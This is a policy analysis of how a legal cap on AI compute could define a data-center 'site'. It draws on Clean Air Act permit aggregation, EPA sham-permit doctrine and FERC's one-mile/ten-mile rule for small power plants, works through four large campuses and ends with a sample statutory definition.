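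Companies can also divide a power plant by type of equipment. In Covington, Georgia, a data center planned 37 diesel generators of its own, and VoltaGrid planned 33 gas generators next to it. Rives (2026) reports in *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision* that local groups asked the state to require one major permit for all 70 because they serve one facility. In August, North Carolina regulators approved two permits for a $10 billion data center after opponents made the same argument.

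The Covington groups knew about the project because Georgia had posted a notice in November 2025, as federal law requires. They later photographed the site, and the state found that the companies had installed generators without permits and ordered work to stop. EPA has proposed to let states drop public notice for minor permits. If they do, neighbors will find it harder to discover that two small applications belong to the same project.

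Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that a minor permit protects a company only if regulators can enforce its limits in practice. Two environmental groups argued in a 2025 letter that some permits for Texas gas plants fail this test, and the same objection came up again in the San Antonio dispute.

### Project aggregation

Regulators use project aggregation to stop companies from dividing one expansion into pieces. Suppose a plant that emits 200 tons of a pollutant adds equipment that emits another 200. If the threshold is 250 tons and the regulator looks only at the new equipment, the company avoids a major permit both times and ends up emitting 400 tons. If the two steps were really one project, the company should have had a major permit for all 400 tons.

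EPA set out its current approach in 2009, suspended it soon afterward and confirmed it in 2018. Changes count as one project if they are "substantially related", which mainly means they depend on each other technically or economically. According to Gibson Dunn, regulators consider the timing of the changes, how the company financed them, what its representatives said about them and whether one change needs the other. EPA presumes changes three or more years apart are separate projects, but a regulator can overcome that presumption with evidence. EPA does not presume that changes made closer together belong to one project.

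Under this standard, the case for counting Abilene's two rounds of permits together is less certain than Buckheit's remarks suggest. The applications were filed about a year apart for the same site, and the developers had announced a larger campus before either. However, the first ten turbines can back up the existing buildings without the other 41. TCEQ says the new equipment will power data center buildings on the site but does not specify which ones, so it might serve later buildings that have their own customers and financing. A regulator would need to see Crusoe's contracts and loan documents to decide.

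EPA also has a doctrine against sham permits, and its 1989 guidance targets companies that accept a limit they don't intend to keep. Floodlight describes sham permits as minor permits that come before major ones, but the order alone doesn't make a permit a sham. The guidance directs officials to look for signs such as a major application filed at about the same time, or loan applications and public statements that assume higher output than the permit allows. A company that honestly planned to stay small and changed its mind has done nothing wrong, so the doctrine depends heavily on documents from the time of the first application.

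A developer can also gain an advantage by building before it has a permit. Under the Clean Air Act, a company needs a major permit before it begins "actual construction", a phrase EPA proposed to redefine in May 2026. According to Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process* (2026), the change would let companies lay concrete pads, install utility lines and put up some building shells while they wait for the permit, as long as they don't build anything that emits pollution or is specifically designed to serve equipment that does. Companies would do this work at their own risk, and EPA says the work would not influence the permit decision.

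This rule would be a poor model for a compute cap, though it is reasonable for a factory with one polluting furnace, where most of the building is harmless. Chips go in last, so if only chip installation required approval, a developer could finish the buildings, the substation and the cooling before a regulator considered whether the campus was too large. A regulator who then refused would leave a nearly complete campus empty, and few governments would do that.

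Developers already take this kind of risk with power. Vantage is building all ten buildings of Stargate Frontier, its campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, at once. According to Cleanview's *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, the original air permit allowed VoltaGrid 210 gas engines with 709 megawatts of capacity, less than half of what the campus needed. In November 2026, when the buildings were well under way, Texas issued a replacement permit for 620 engines and 2,582 megawatts.

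### Installed chips, energized power or designed capacity

The law also has to specify what it counts at a campus that is still growing. It could count installed chips, which are already in the racks; energized power, which is the electricity supply already connected to the halls; or designed capacity, which is what the campus could hold once every planned hall is finished.

Installed and designed capacity can be far apart at a growing campus. At the end of 2025, the Abilene campus had 255,000 H100e running out of a planned 1,019,000. Under the illustrative limit of 500,000, the campus would not have exceeded a cap on installed chips until May 2026, while a cap on designed capacity would have blocked the plan before construction began in 2024.

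Installed chips are the most accurate measure of what a site can do today, and a treaty inspector would want to count them. But the count comes too late to affect the site's design, and it requires access to the data halls because inspectors can't count chips from satellite images.

Energized power is easier to check, because utilities meter it and substations are visible from above. But the amount of computing each megawatt supports depends on the chips. Abilene has about 1,240 H100e per megawatt of IT power, while Epoch expects about 3,000 at Stargate Frontier, which will have newer chips. Permits for on-site generators are an even rougher guide to computing capacity. Frontier's engines will have 2,582 megawatts of capacity for a planned 1,400 megawatts of IT power, because the campus also needs electricity for cooling and probably spare engines.

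Designed capacity gives the earliest warning, but many designs are never built. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that companies have asked to connect 474 gigawatts of large loads to the Texas grid, more than five times its record demand, and that the chairman of the state's utility commission doubts much of it will materialize. Permits overstate construction too. Cleanview counted 24 gigawatts of permitted gas plants for Texas data centers in November 2026, of which about 3 gigawatts were operating or under construction. If a cap counted every announced plan, a developer that exaggerated its plans to impress investors could exceed the limit before it owned any chips.

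Air regulators judge a new source of pollution by what it could emit at full use, unless an enforceable limit holds it lower. A compute cap could likewise count the designed capacity of every hall for which the developer has land, a building permit and a source of power, and let the developer reduce the total by accepting a limit that inspectors can check. One such limit would be a transformer too small to supply a planned fourth hall. A promise to leave half the racks empty would qualify only if the developer also had to report its chip count every month and let inspectors verify it.

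In that case, the regulator would approve the design before the developer built the shells, and would find a violation only when the number of installed chips exceeded the cap. The developer would learn early what it could build, and would not be fined for chips it had planned but not installed.

### When a later phase joins the first

Air pollution law needs project aggregation because its thresholds apply to the size of a change. A compute cap limits a site's total, so each new phase could be counted with the earlier ones, however many years separate them. A hall built in 2027 can still train models alongside one built in 2037. A regulator should add up all the compute within the site boundary every time a developer applies to install more.

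This running total removes most of the need for a look-back period. Regulators also wouldn't have to argue about whether two phases were "substantially related" or look for evidence of what the developer intended. If Crusoe had to count every chip on the Abilene campus, it wouldn't matter whether the company had planned all eight buildings in 2024 or decided to add the last six later.

Look-back rules would still be necessary for chips that leave the total. For example, a developer at its limit could sell a finished hall to an investment fund, apply to build a replacement next door and later rent the old hall back. Under a control test, the sale would lower the developer's total as soon as it closed. The cap could keep a sold hall in the seller's total for several years unless the buyer fills it with its own work. The same rule could apply when a company removes a fiber link to separate two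 sites.

A three-year look-back would be too short. The Abilene campus alone took almost that long, with construction starting in the summer of 2024 and the last buildings probably opening around November 2026, and Epoch expects work on Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Wisconsin site to continue into 2028. If the look-back started with the first phase, a developer could finish the campus just as it expired. Five years from the sale or disconnection would be safer. Waiting that long would put a developer far behind its rivals in today's market, where the capacity of the largest data center doubles every seven months, but much less so under a working cap, which would hold back the rivals too.

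Legislators also have to choose a date from which new capacity counts, and Texas shows how much could be approved before such a date. The governor ordered a pause on environmental permits for data centers in September 2026, and regulators resumed their reviews in November, after he lost his bid for reelection, according to KRWG's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised her own pause but doesn't take office until 19 January. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* estimates that the state could approve another 4 to 8 gigawatts of gas plants before then, and reports that Hinojosa says she can't stop data centers that already have their permits. A compute cap that exempted every approved project would encourage a similar rush for approvals. Legislators could instead exempt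 only chips installed by the day the bill was introduced, and give developers with half-built campuses time to find another use for the space.

### A campus built in four phases

Suppose a developer wants a campus of four halls, each with 200,000 H100e at 8-bit precision, under the illustrative cap of 500,000. One company owns and uses everything, so all four boundary tests treat the campus as one site. The developer applies for one hall at a time. The table gives the capacity a regulator would compare with the cap under three rules.

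| Application | New hall alone | Halls applied for in the past three years | All halls on the campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall 1, January 2027 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Hall 2, January 2028 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Hall 3, January 2030 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Hall 4, January 2031 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 |

A regulator who considers each application alone approves all four halls, and the campus ends up 60 percent over the cap. The result is the same with a three-year look-back, because the developer chose dates so that no more than two halls ever count together. If it had applied for Hall 3 in January 2029, the total would have been 600,000 and the regulator would have refused. The look-back therefore delays the developer by one year. Evidence that the developer always planned four halls could overcome the three-year presumption, but the regulator would have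 to find it and might have to defend the decision in court.

Under the running total, the developer can fill only half of Hall 3 and none of Hall 4. But if the regulator learns of this plan in 2030, the developer may already have paid for a substation large enough for four halls. A review of designed capacity in January 2027 would have revealed the problem before construction. The developer could then have planned two and a half halls, or put the rest elsewhere.

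The developer might apply for Hall 1 without disclosing the others. The regulator could compare the application with the land purchase, the size of the grid connection and what the company has told lenders. EPA considers much the same evidence when it suspects a sham permit. The developer would need to explain a substation with four times the power that Hall 1 needs. The penalty for concealment should include losing the right to fill the later halls, since a fine would be small compared with the value of 300,000 extra H100e.

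A developer that stopped after Hall 2 could still exceed the cap by replacing its chips. Suppose that in 2032 it refits both halls with chips that do 2.4 times as much computing per watt, roughly the difference between Abilene and the plans for Stargate Frontier. The campus would go from 400,000 H100e to about 970,000 without a new building or more power. The developer would not need a construction permit, so a rule that applied only to new phases would not cover the change. The cap has to treat a replacement of chips as a new phase and require the developer to report it before the new chips arrive.

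## Combining the tests, with four campuses worked through

Legislators can combine several boundary tests in one cap, and how they join the tests matters about as much as which ones they choose.

The Clean Air Act counts two activities as one source only if they meet all three of its conditions. Under a compute cap written this way, a developer would look for the condition that is cheapest to fail. Suppose the law counts two halls as one data center only if they are close together, under the same control and connected by fast fiber. Suppose also that building the second hall in another county would cost an extra $2 billion, renting it from an investment fund would cost an extra $300 million, and leaving out the fiber would cost $50 million in lost efficiency. The developer would leave out the fiber and get a second allowance for $50 million.

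MIRI's draft treaty, on the If Anyone Builds It website, counts chips as a single cluster if they meet any one of its conditions on location, bandwidth and joint work. Under such a rule, the developer in the example would have to separate the halls in all three ways to keep them from counting as one, at a cost of $2.35 billion. But the rule wrongly joins sites whenever any one of its conditions does. It would count Google's and Meta's sites in New Albany as one because they are neighbors, and two distant cloud campuses as one because one backs up the other.

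A presumption is a compromise between the two. The regulator starts from a default answer, and whoever disagrees has to produce evidence. The closest legal parallel is a federal limit on small power plants. It restricts capacity per site, as a compute cap would, and regulators have had to deal with developers who split their projects to fit.

### The 80-megawatt limit

Established utilities were reluctant to buy from independent power producers. To encourage these producers, Congress in 1978 required utilities to buy the output of small renewable plants at the price they would otherwise have paid for the power. A plant qualifies only if its capacity, added to that of any others "located at the same site", is no more than 80 megawatts. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) determines what counts as the same site.

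FERC's first rule, in 1980, set a flat one-mile limit. *SEIA v. FERC*, the Ninth Circuit's 2023 decision on the rule's replacement, explains that two plants were at the same site if they were within a mile of each other, used the same energy source and had the same owner. Plants more than a mile apart were separate. FERC admitted that the distance was "essentially arbitrary", but it rejected a rebuttable presumption as "burdensome and confusing" and kept the rule for decades. Landowners and utilities argued that a mile's separation created only a presumption that plants were separate, but they lost, according to the law firm Stoel Rives' alert *FERC Confirms That Its "One-Mile" Rule is a Safe Harbor*.

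Some developers took advantage of the one-mile rule by dividing large projects into plants small enough to qualify and placing them slightly more than a mile apart. Wind and solar farms are easy to divide this way because they consist of many small generators, much as Meta's Prometheus consists largely of tents. FERC replaced the rule in Order 872, *Qualifying Facility Rates and Requirements Implementation Issues* (2020), while conceding that the practice might not be common. One developer, sPower, objected that companies obeying a clear rule could hardly be circumventing it. That is a fair complaint about FERC's drafting, but Congress had limited the size of plants, and the one-mile rule was only FERC's way of measuring them.

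The current regulation, eCFR's *Criteria for qualifying small power production facilities*, has three distance bands. They apply only to plants that have the same or affiliated owners and use the same energy source:

| Distance between the plants | How FERC treats them |
|---|---|
| One mile or less | One site, whatever the evidence |
| More than one mile but less than ten | Separate sites, unless evidence shows otherwise |
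| Ten miles or more | Separate sites, whatever the evidence |

FERC measures the distance between the nearest pieces of generating equipment, though it can waive the calculation for good cause. *An Opportunity For FERC To Clarify The 1-Mile Rule* (Cannon and Whites, 2017) describes a wind developer's proposal to measure from each project's "weighted geographic center" instead. By that method, two wind farms could have turbines a few hundred meters apart and still count as separate. FERC worried that developers could easily game it, which is also a good reason to measure data centers from wall to wall.

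Critics said a ten-mile limit was as arbitrary as a one-mile limit. Terna Energy calculated that the area in which a second plant might be counted as part of the same site would grow from about 3 square miles to more than 300. NorthWestern, a utility in Montana, wanted a longer limit because ten miles is not far there. FERC replied that the size of a utility's territory is irrelevant to whether two plants share a site. The Ninth Circuit upheld the ten-mile limit, reasoning that a speed limit of 55 miles per hour isn't arbitrary just because 50 or 60 would work equally well.

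The solar industry's main legal argument was that "site" is a geographic word, so owners and contracts are irrelevant. The court disagreed, reasoning that nobody would normally say a zoo and a reservoir more than a mile apart were at one site, but it is natural to say so of the Central Park Zoo and the Central Park Reservoir. The judges sent the order back only because FERC had skipped an environmental review, and they left the rule in force. Their reasoning relied on a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. However, the statute expressly gives FERC the job of defining the site, and a compute cap should give its regulator the same job.

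### Evidence that can join two sites

In the middle band, FERC weighs many factors case by case. No single factor is decisive, except that plants with unaffiliated owners are never treated as being at the same site, so their capacities are never added together under the 80-megawatt limit. The table lists the main factors with their nearest equivalents for data centers. The equivalents and the weights are inferences, since FERC's order doesn't address computing.

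| What the power plants share | Equivalent for data centers | Weight it deserves under a compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| Owner or controlling company | Chip owner or user | Heavy |
| Control systems | Software that assigns work to chips in both halls | Heavy |
| Buyer of the power | Customer that has reserved the chips | Heavy |
| Transformers, power lines or grid connection | Substation or gas plant | Moderate |
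| Land, leases, access roads or permits | Parcel, lease or building permit | Moderate |
| Operator or maintenance company | Data center operator | Light |
| Lenders or investors | Lenders or investors | Light |
| Construction, sales contracts or opening dates within 12 months | Phases built within a year of each other | Light |
| Engineering or purchasing contracts | Joint order for chips or cooling equipment | Light |

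The lighter weights reflect objections that the solar industry raised. A handful of companies maintain nearly half of the country's solar plants, according to North Carolina's justice department, so a shared operator is weak evidence that two plants are one. Lenders often finance unrelated plants as a bundle, and neighbors share grid equipment to save money. Two plants may open in the same year because prices were good. A shared developer is similarly weak evidence for data centers, since Crusoe, QTS and Vantage each build for several rival companies.

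A shared buyer should count for much more in computing than in electricity. Two solar farms may sell to the same utility because it is the only one nearby, and the utility has no say in how they are run, but a customer that reserves the chips in two halls decides what both compute.

FERC also considered developers who arrange their shareholdings so that two companies aren't formally affiliated. NorthWestern gave the example of a 5 percent stake between plants that share a grid connection. FERC can treat companies as affiliates if they are unlikely to bargain at arm's length. A compute cap could apply the same test to an investment fund that buys a hall for a developer and rents it back on terms no independent landlord would accept.

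### How Dalreed Solar lost its status

According to JD Supra, Dalreed Solar appears to have been the first plant to lose its status under the new factors. In January 2022 the company notified FERC that it planned a 40-megawatt solar plant in Gilliam County, Oregon. Its owner, Energy of Utah, planned two more plants of 80 megawatts each, 1.75 and 6.26 miles away. Each of the three unbuilt plants met the limit by itself, but together they would have had 200 megawatts.

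Portland General Electric, the utility that would have had to buy the power, protested. FERC's *Order Revoking Status as a Qualifying Small Power Production Facility* (2022) sets out both sides' arguments. The utility pointed out that the three plants had the same owner, stood on the same farm company's land, and shared transformers and a single 200-megawatt request to connect to the grid. Dalreed answered that the farm covers about 145 square miles, and that its plant was in a different county from the other two, with its own lease and permits. It said the plants shared a grid request only because separate requests had failed. Dalreed also didn't know yet who would own or run the plants once they opened.

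FERC revoked the plant's status in May 2022. It specifically noted the common owner and operator, according to JD Supra, and it rejected Dalreed's claim that shared grid equipment was irrelevant. The county line did not prevent the revocation, which matters for Abilene, where Vantage's campus is in the next county. The order covered only the 40-megawatt plant whose filing the utility had protested. Under a compute cap, a regulator could likewise refuse the newest hall instead of ordering every hall on the merged site to shrink.

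Dalreed had first registered its plant in June 2020, before the new rule, but that didn't help because it filed again in 2021 and 2022 (Kirkland & Ellis, 2022). Under Order 872, other companies can challenge an existing plant only after a substantive change, such as a change of 5 percent in its capacity or 10 percent in its ownership. A compute cap could likewise protect existing sites until the owner installs faster chips.

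FERC's burden of proof is harder to copy for data centers. FERC presumes that plants in the middle band are separate, so the challenger has to prove otherwise. Portland General asked Dalreed about its permits, financing and construction contracts and got no reply. Dalreed argued that it had no duty to answer, because FERC had considered letting utilities demand such information and decided against it. The utility still had a strong case, partly because it had received the shared grid request itself. Someone trying to prove that two data centers are one site would rarely have a document like that, since leases and network plans are private. Under a compute cap, it makes more sense to presume that nearby halls under the same control are one site and let the developer, who has the documents, prove otherwise.

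Data center developers would also have more reason to fight over the boundary than power plant owners do. A power plant that exceeds 80 megawatts loses its guaranteed buyer and some exemptions from regulation, but its owner can still build it. Under a compute cap, a data center developer could not install chips beyond the cap.

FERC relies on owners to report changes, and it has become strict about late reports. Nixon Peabody (2026) describes seven small solar plants that Goldman Sachs Renewable Power acquired in 2019 and 2020. The plants reported their new owner between six months and about a year late. FERC held that small plants lose their exemptions as soon as their filings become inaccurate. According to Mondaq, owners must also report a new affiliated plant within a mile, and plants that report late may have to pay customers interest on what they earned in the meantime. A similar penalty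 would suit a compute cap if it rose with the number of chips and days involved.

### Four developments under four tests

The next table applies each boundary test to the four developments, using Epoch AI's figures for November 2026. Each cell gives the number of facilities and the computing capacity of the largest, in H100e at 8-bit precision. The tests need exact terms to give any answer, so the table uses these versions:

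- **Distance:** buildings within a mile of each other count together, whoever owns them, and so do chains of such buildings.
- **Control:** buildings within ten miles of each other count together if the same company owns or has reserved their chips.
- **Network:** buildings count together at any distance if dedicated fiber connects their chips.
- **Declared site:** the government follows the chemical weapons treaty and declares each local group of buildings under one parent company.

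| Development | Distance | Control | Network | Declared site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis and Southaven | 2 facilities; 1,112,000 | 1 facility; 1,388,000 | 1 or 2 facilities; 1,388,000 or 1,112,000 | 2 facilities; 1,112,000 |
| Abilene | 1 facility; 1,019,000 | 1 facility; 1,019,000 | 1 facility; 1,019,000 | 1 facility; 1,019,000 |
| New Albany | 1 facility; 770,000 plus Google's chips | 2 facilities; 770,000 | 2 facilities; at least 770,000 | 2 facilities; 770,000 |
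| Fairwater | 2 facilities; 769,000 | 2 facilities; 769,000 | 1 facility; at least 1,215,000 | 2 facilities; 769,000 |

The network column assumes that the buildings on each campus are connected to each other, which is likely, though outsiders can't confirm it. The Memphis row assumes that Epoch AI's total for Colossus 2 includes Colossus 3. If it doesn't, both Memphis figures are about 300,000 too low. The New Albany row covers Meta's buildings and Google's data center across the street. Epoch's figure for Prometheus doesn't include Google's chips there, and Google's wider group of sites around Columbus might hold fewer or more chips than Meta's.

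Every development exceeds the illustrative cap of 500,000 H100e under every test, so the choice of test mostly affects how many chips the companies must remove. If Colossus 1 is a separate site, SpaceXAI must remove 612,000 H100e from Colossus 2 and can keep all of Colossus 1. If they are one site, it must remove 888,000 in total. Microsoft must remove 269,000 from Atlanta if the two Fairwater campuses are separate sites, or 715,000 in total if they are one.

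Under a cap of 1.2 million H100e, the legality of some campuses would depend on the boundary test. Colossus 2 and the two Fairwater campuses would each be under the cap if counted separately, but Memphis would exceed it if counted as one site, and so would Fairwater. Abilene would be under the cap by every test. A legislature that sets its cap before choosing a boundary test therefore leaves open which of these campuses would be legal.

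**Memphis.** Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 count as one site under the control test, because SpaceXAI decides what goes into both, and as two under the distance test, because they are eight miles apart. If the cap is meant to slow down a treaty violator, it is better to count them as one, since a single owner could connect them. If it is meant to protect neighbors, it is better to count them as two, because they are in different neighborhoods and only Colossus 1 takes power from the public grid. If it is meant to limit the largest training run, the answer depends on whether dedicated fiber connects them, which isn't clear.

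Under FERC's bands, Colossus 1 would be presumed a separate site, but a challenger could try to show otherwise. The evidence for treating the two sites as one would be strong, because they share a parent company, an operator and a large customer, Anthropic, whose contract covers both. But they occupy separate properties, and SpaceXAI developed them one after the other. FERC treated Dalreed and plants up to 6.26 miles away as one site on similar evidence.

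Google's and Meta's data centers in New Albany count as one only under the distance test. That suits a cap meant to protect neighbors, but not a cap on training runs. FERC's rule would count them separately, however close they are, because their owners are unrelated.

**Fairwater.** Only the network test joins the Wisconsin and Georgia campuses, which is the right result for a cap on training runs. The figure is a minimum because the same network also reaches older Microsoft sites. Under FERC's bands, the campuses would be separate regardless of the evidence, so a cap on training runs can't use a ten-mile cutoff without an exception for linked sites. For neighbors and inspectors, it makes sense to count two sites, because a substation in Fayetteville doesn't affect anyone in Mount Pleasant and no inspection team can cover both in a day.

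At Abilene, the tests agree only because the neighboring data centers haven't opened yet. Once Microsoft's buildings and the Vantage campus are running, the distance test will probably count everything as one site. The control test will count Vantage's campus and the eight Stargate buildings as one site of about 5.2 million H100e and exclude Microsoft's buildings. A government could declare three sites by counting each fenced area separately.

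A government could also draw smaller sites than the table assumes. It could keep every site under the cap by dividing Abilene's eight buildings into groups of three, three and two, with at most 382,000 H100e each, and Atlanta's four into pairs of about 385,000 each. This wouldn't work at Colossus 2 on the November figures. Only two buildings were running there, so at least one must have held 556,000 H100e or more, and the government would have had to draw a boundary through a building to get under the cap.

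The table also shows that the count depends on how a rule combines the tests. If a law treated sites as one facility only when they were near each other, under common control and linked by a network, it would count two facilities in Memphis, one in Abilene, two in New Albany and two for Fairwater. If meeting any one of these tests were enough, it would count one facility in each row.

### A sample definition

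The following definition is for a national cap on the largest training runs. It uses all three structures and FERC's distances but reverses the presumption. The distances and the bandwidth are placeholders that a legislature would have to justify.

1. A company controls a hall if it decides which AI chips go into the hall or has reserved their use. A company and its affiliates count as one.
2. Halls that one company controls are one site if their nearest walls are a mile or less apart. A chain of such halls is one site up to a length of ten miles.
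3. The regulator presumes that halls one company controls are one site if they are more than one mile but less than ten miles apart. The company can rebut this by proving that no dedicated link faster than 1 Tbit/s connects their chips and that they have not shared a training run in the past five years.
4. Halls at any distance, whoever controls them, are one site while they contribute to the same training run. The regulator presumes that they do if a dedicated link faster than 1 Tbit/s connects their chips, and the operators can prove otherwise.
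5. All other halls are separate sites.

Under this definition, Colossus 2 and Colossus 3 are one site, despite the state line between them. Colossus 1 is part of that site too unless SpaceXAI can prove that the chips there have no fast link to the others and haven't trained a model with them. Meta's buildings are one site and Google's are another. The two Fairwater campuses are one site unless Microsoft can prove that it doesn't use their link for training. In Abilene, the Vantage campus is at least presumed to be part of the same site as the Stargate buildings, and Microsoft's neighboring buildings stay separate unless someone connects them.

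The definition sometimes joins halls that should be separate. Suppose a cloud company owns 300,000 H100e in each of two halls half a mile apart. It has rented each hall to a different AI developer for ten years, and no cable connects the halls. Neither developer can train a model on more than 300,000 H100e, but the cloud company decides which chips go into both halls, so the definition counts them as one site of 600,000 H100e, which is over the cap. If another company had bought the chips in the second hall, both halls would be lawful, although the users and the computing would be the same. A waiver for good cause, like FERC's, could fix this case. The regulator would have to check regularly that the halls were still separate, because the cloud company could run a cable between them in days.

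The definition also separates some halls that should count together. Suppose a company builds two campuses eleven miles apart, each with 490,000 H100e, and lays fiber between them but doesn't install the equipment to use it. Both are lawful under the cap. Within weeks, the company could connect them and train a model on 980,000 H100e. That would break the fourth rule, but a company might accept the penalty to finish a model ahead of its rivals, and a government leaving a treaty wouldn't care about penalties.

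Developers would probably start building just over ten miles apart as quickly as power companies started building just over one mile apart. A twenty-mile limit would push them farther out, but it would quadruple the area around each hall, from about 314 square miles to about 1,257. In a region like central Ohio, that could bring most of a company's data centers under one cap. It would be better to keep the ten-mile limit and treat unused fiber as a working link when it connects two large campuses under the same control. To keep the campuses separate under the cap, the company would then have to leave the fiber out, so connecting them later would require digging and take months instead of weeks.
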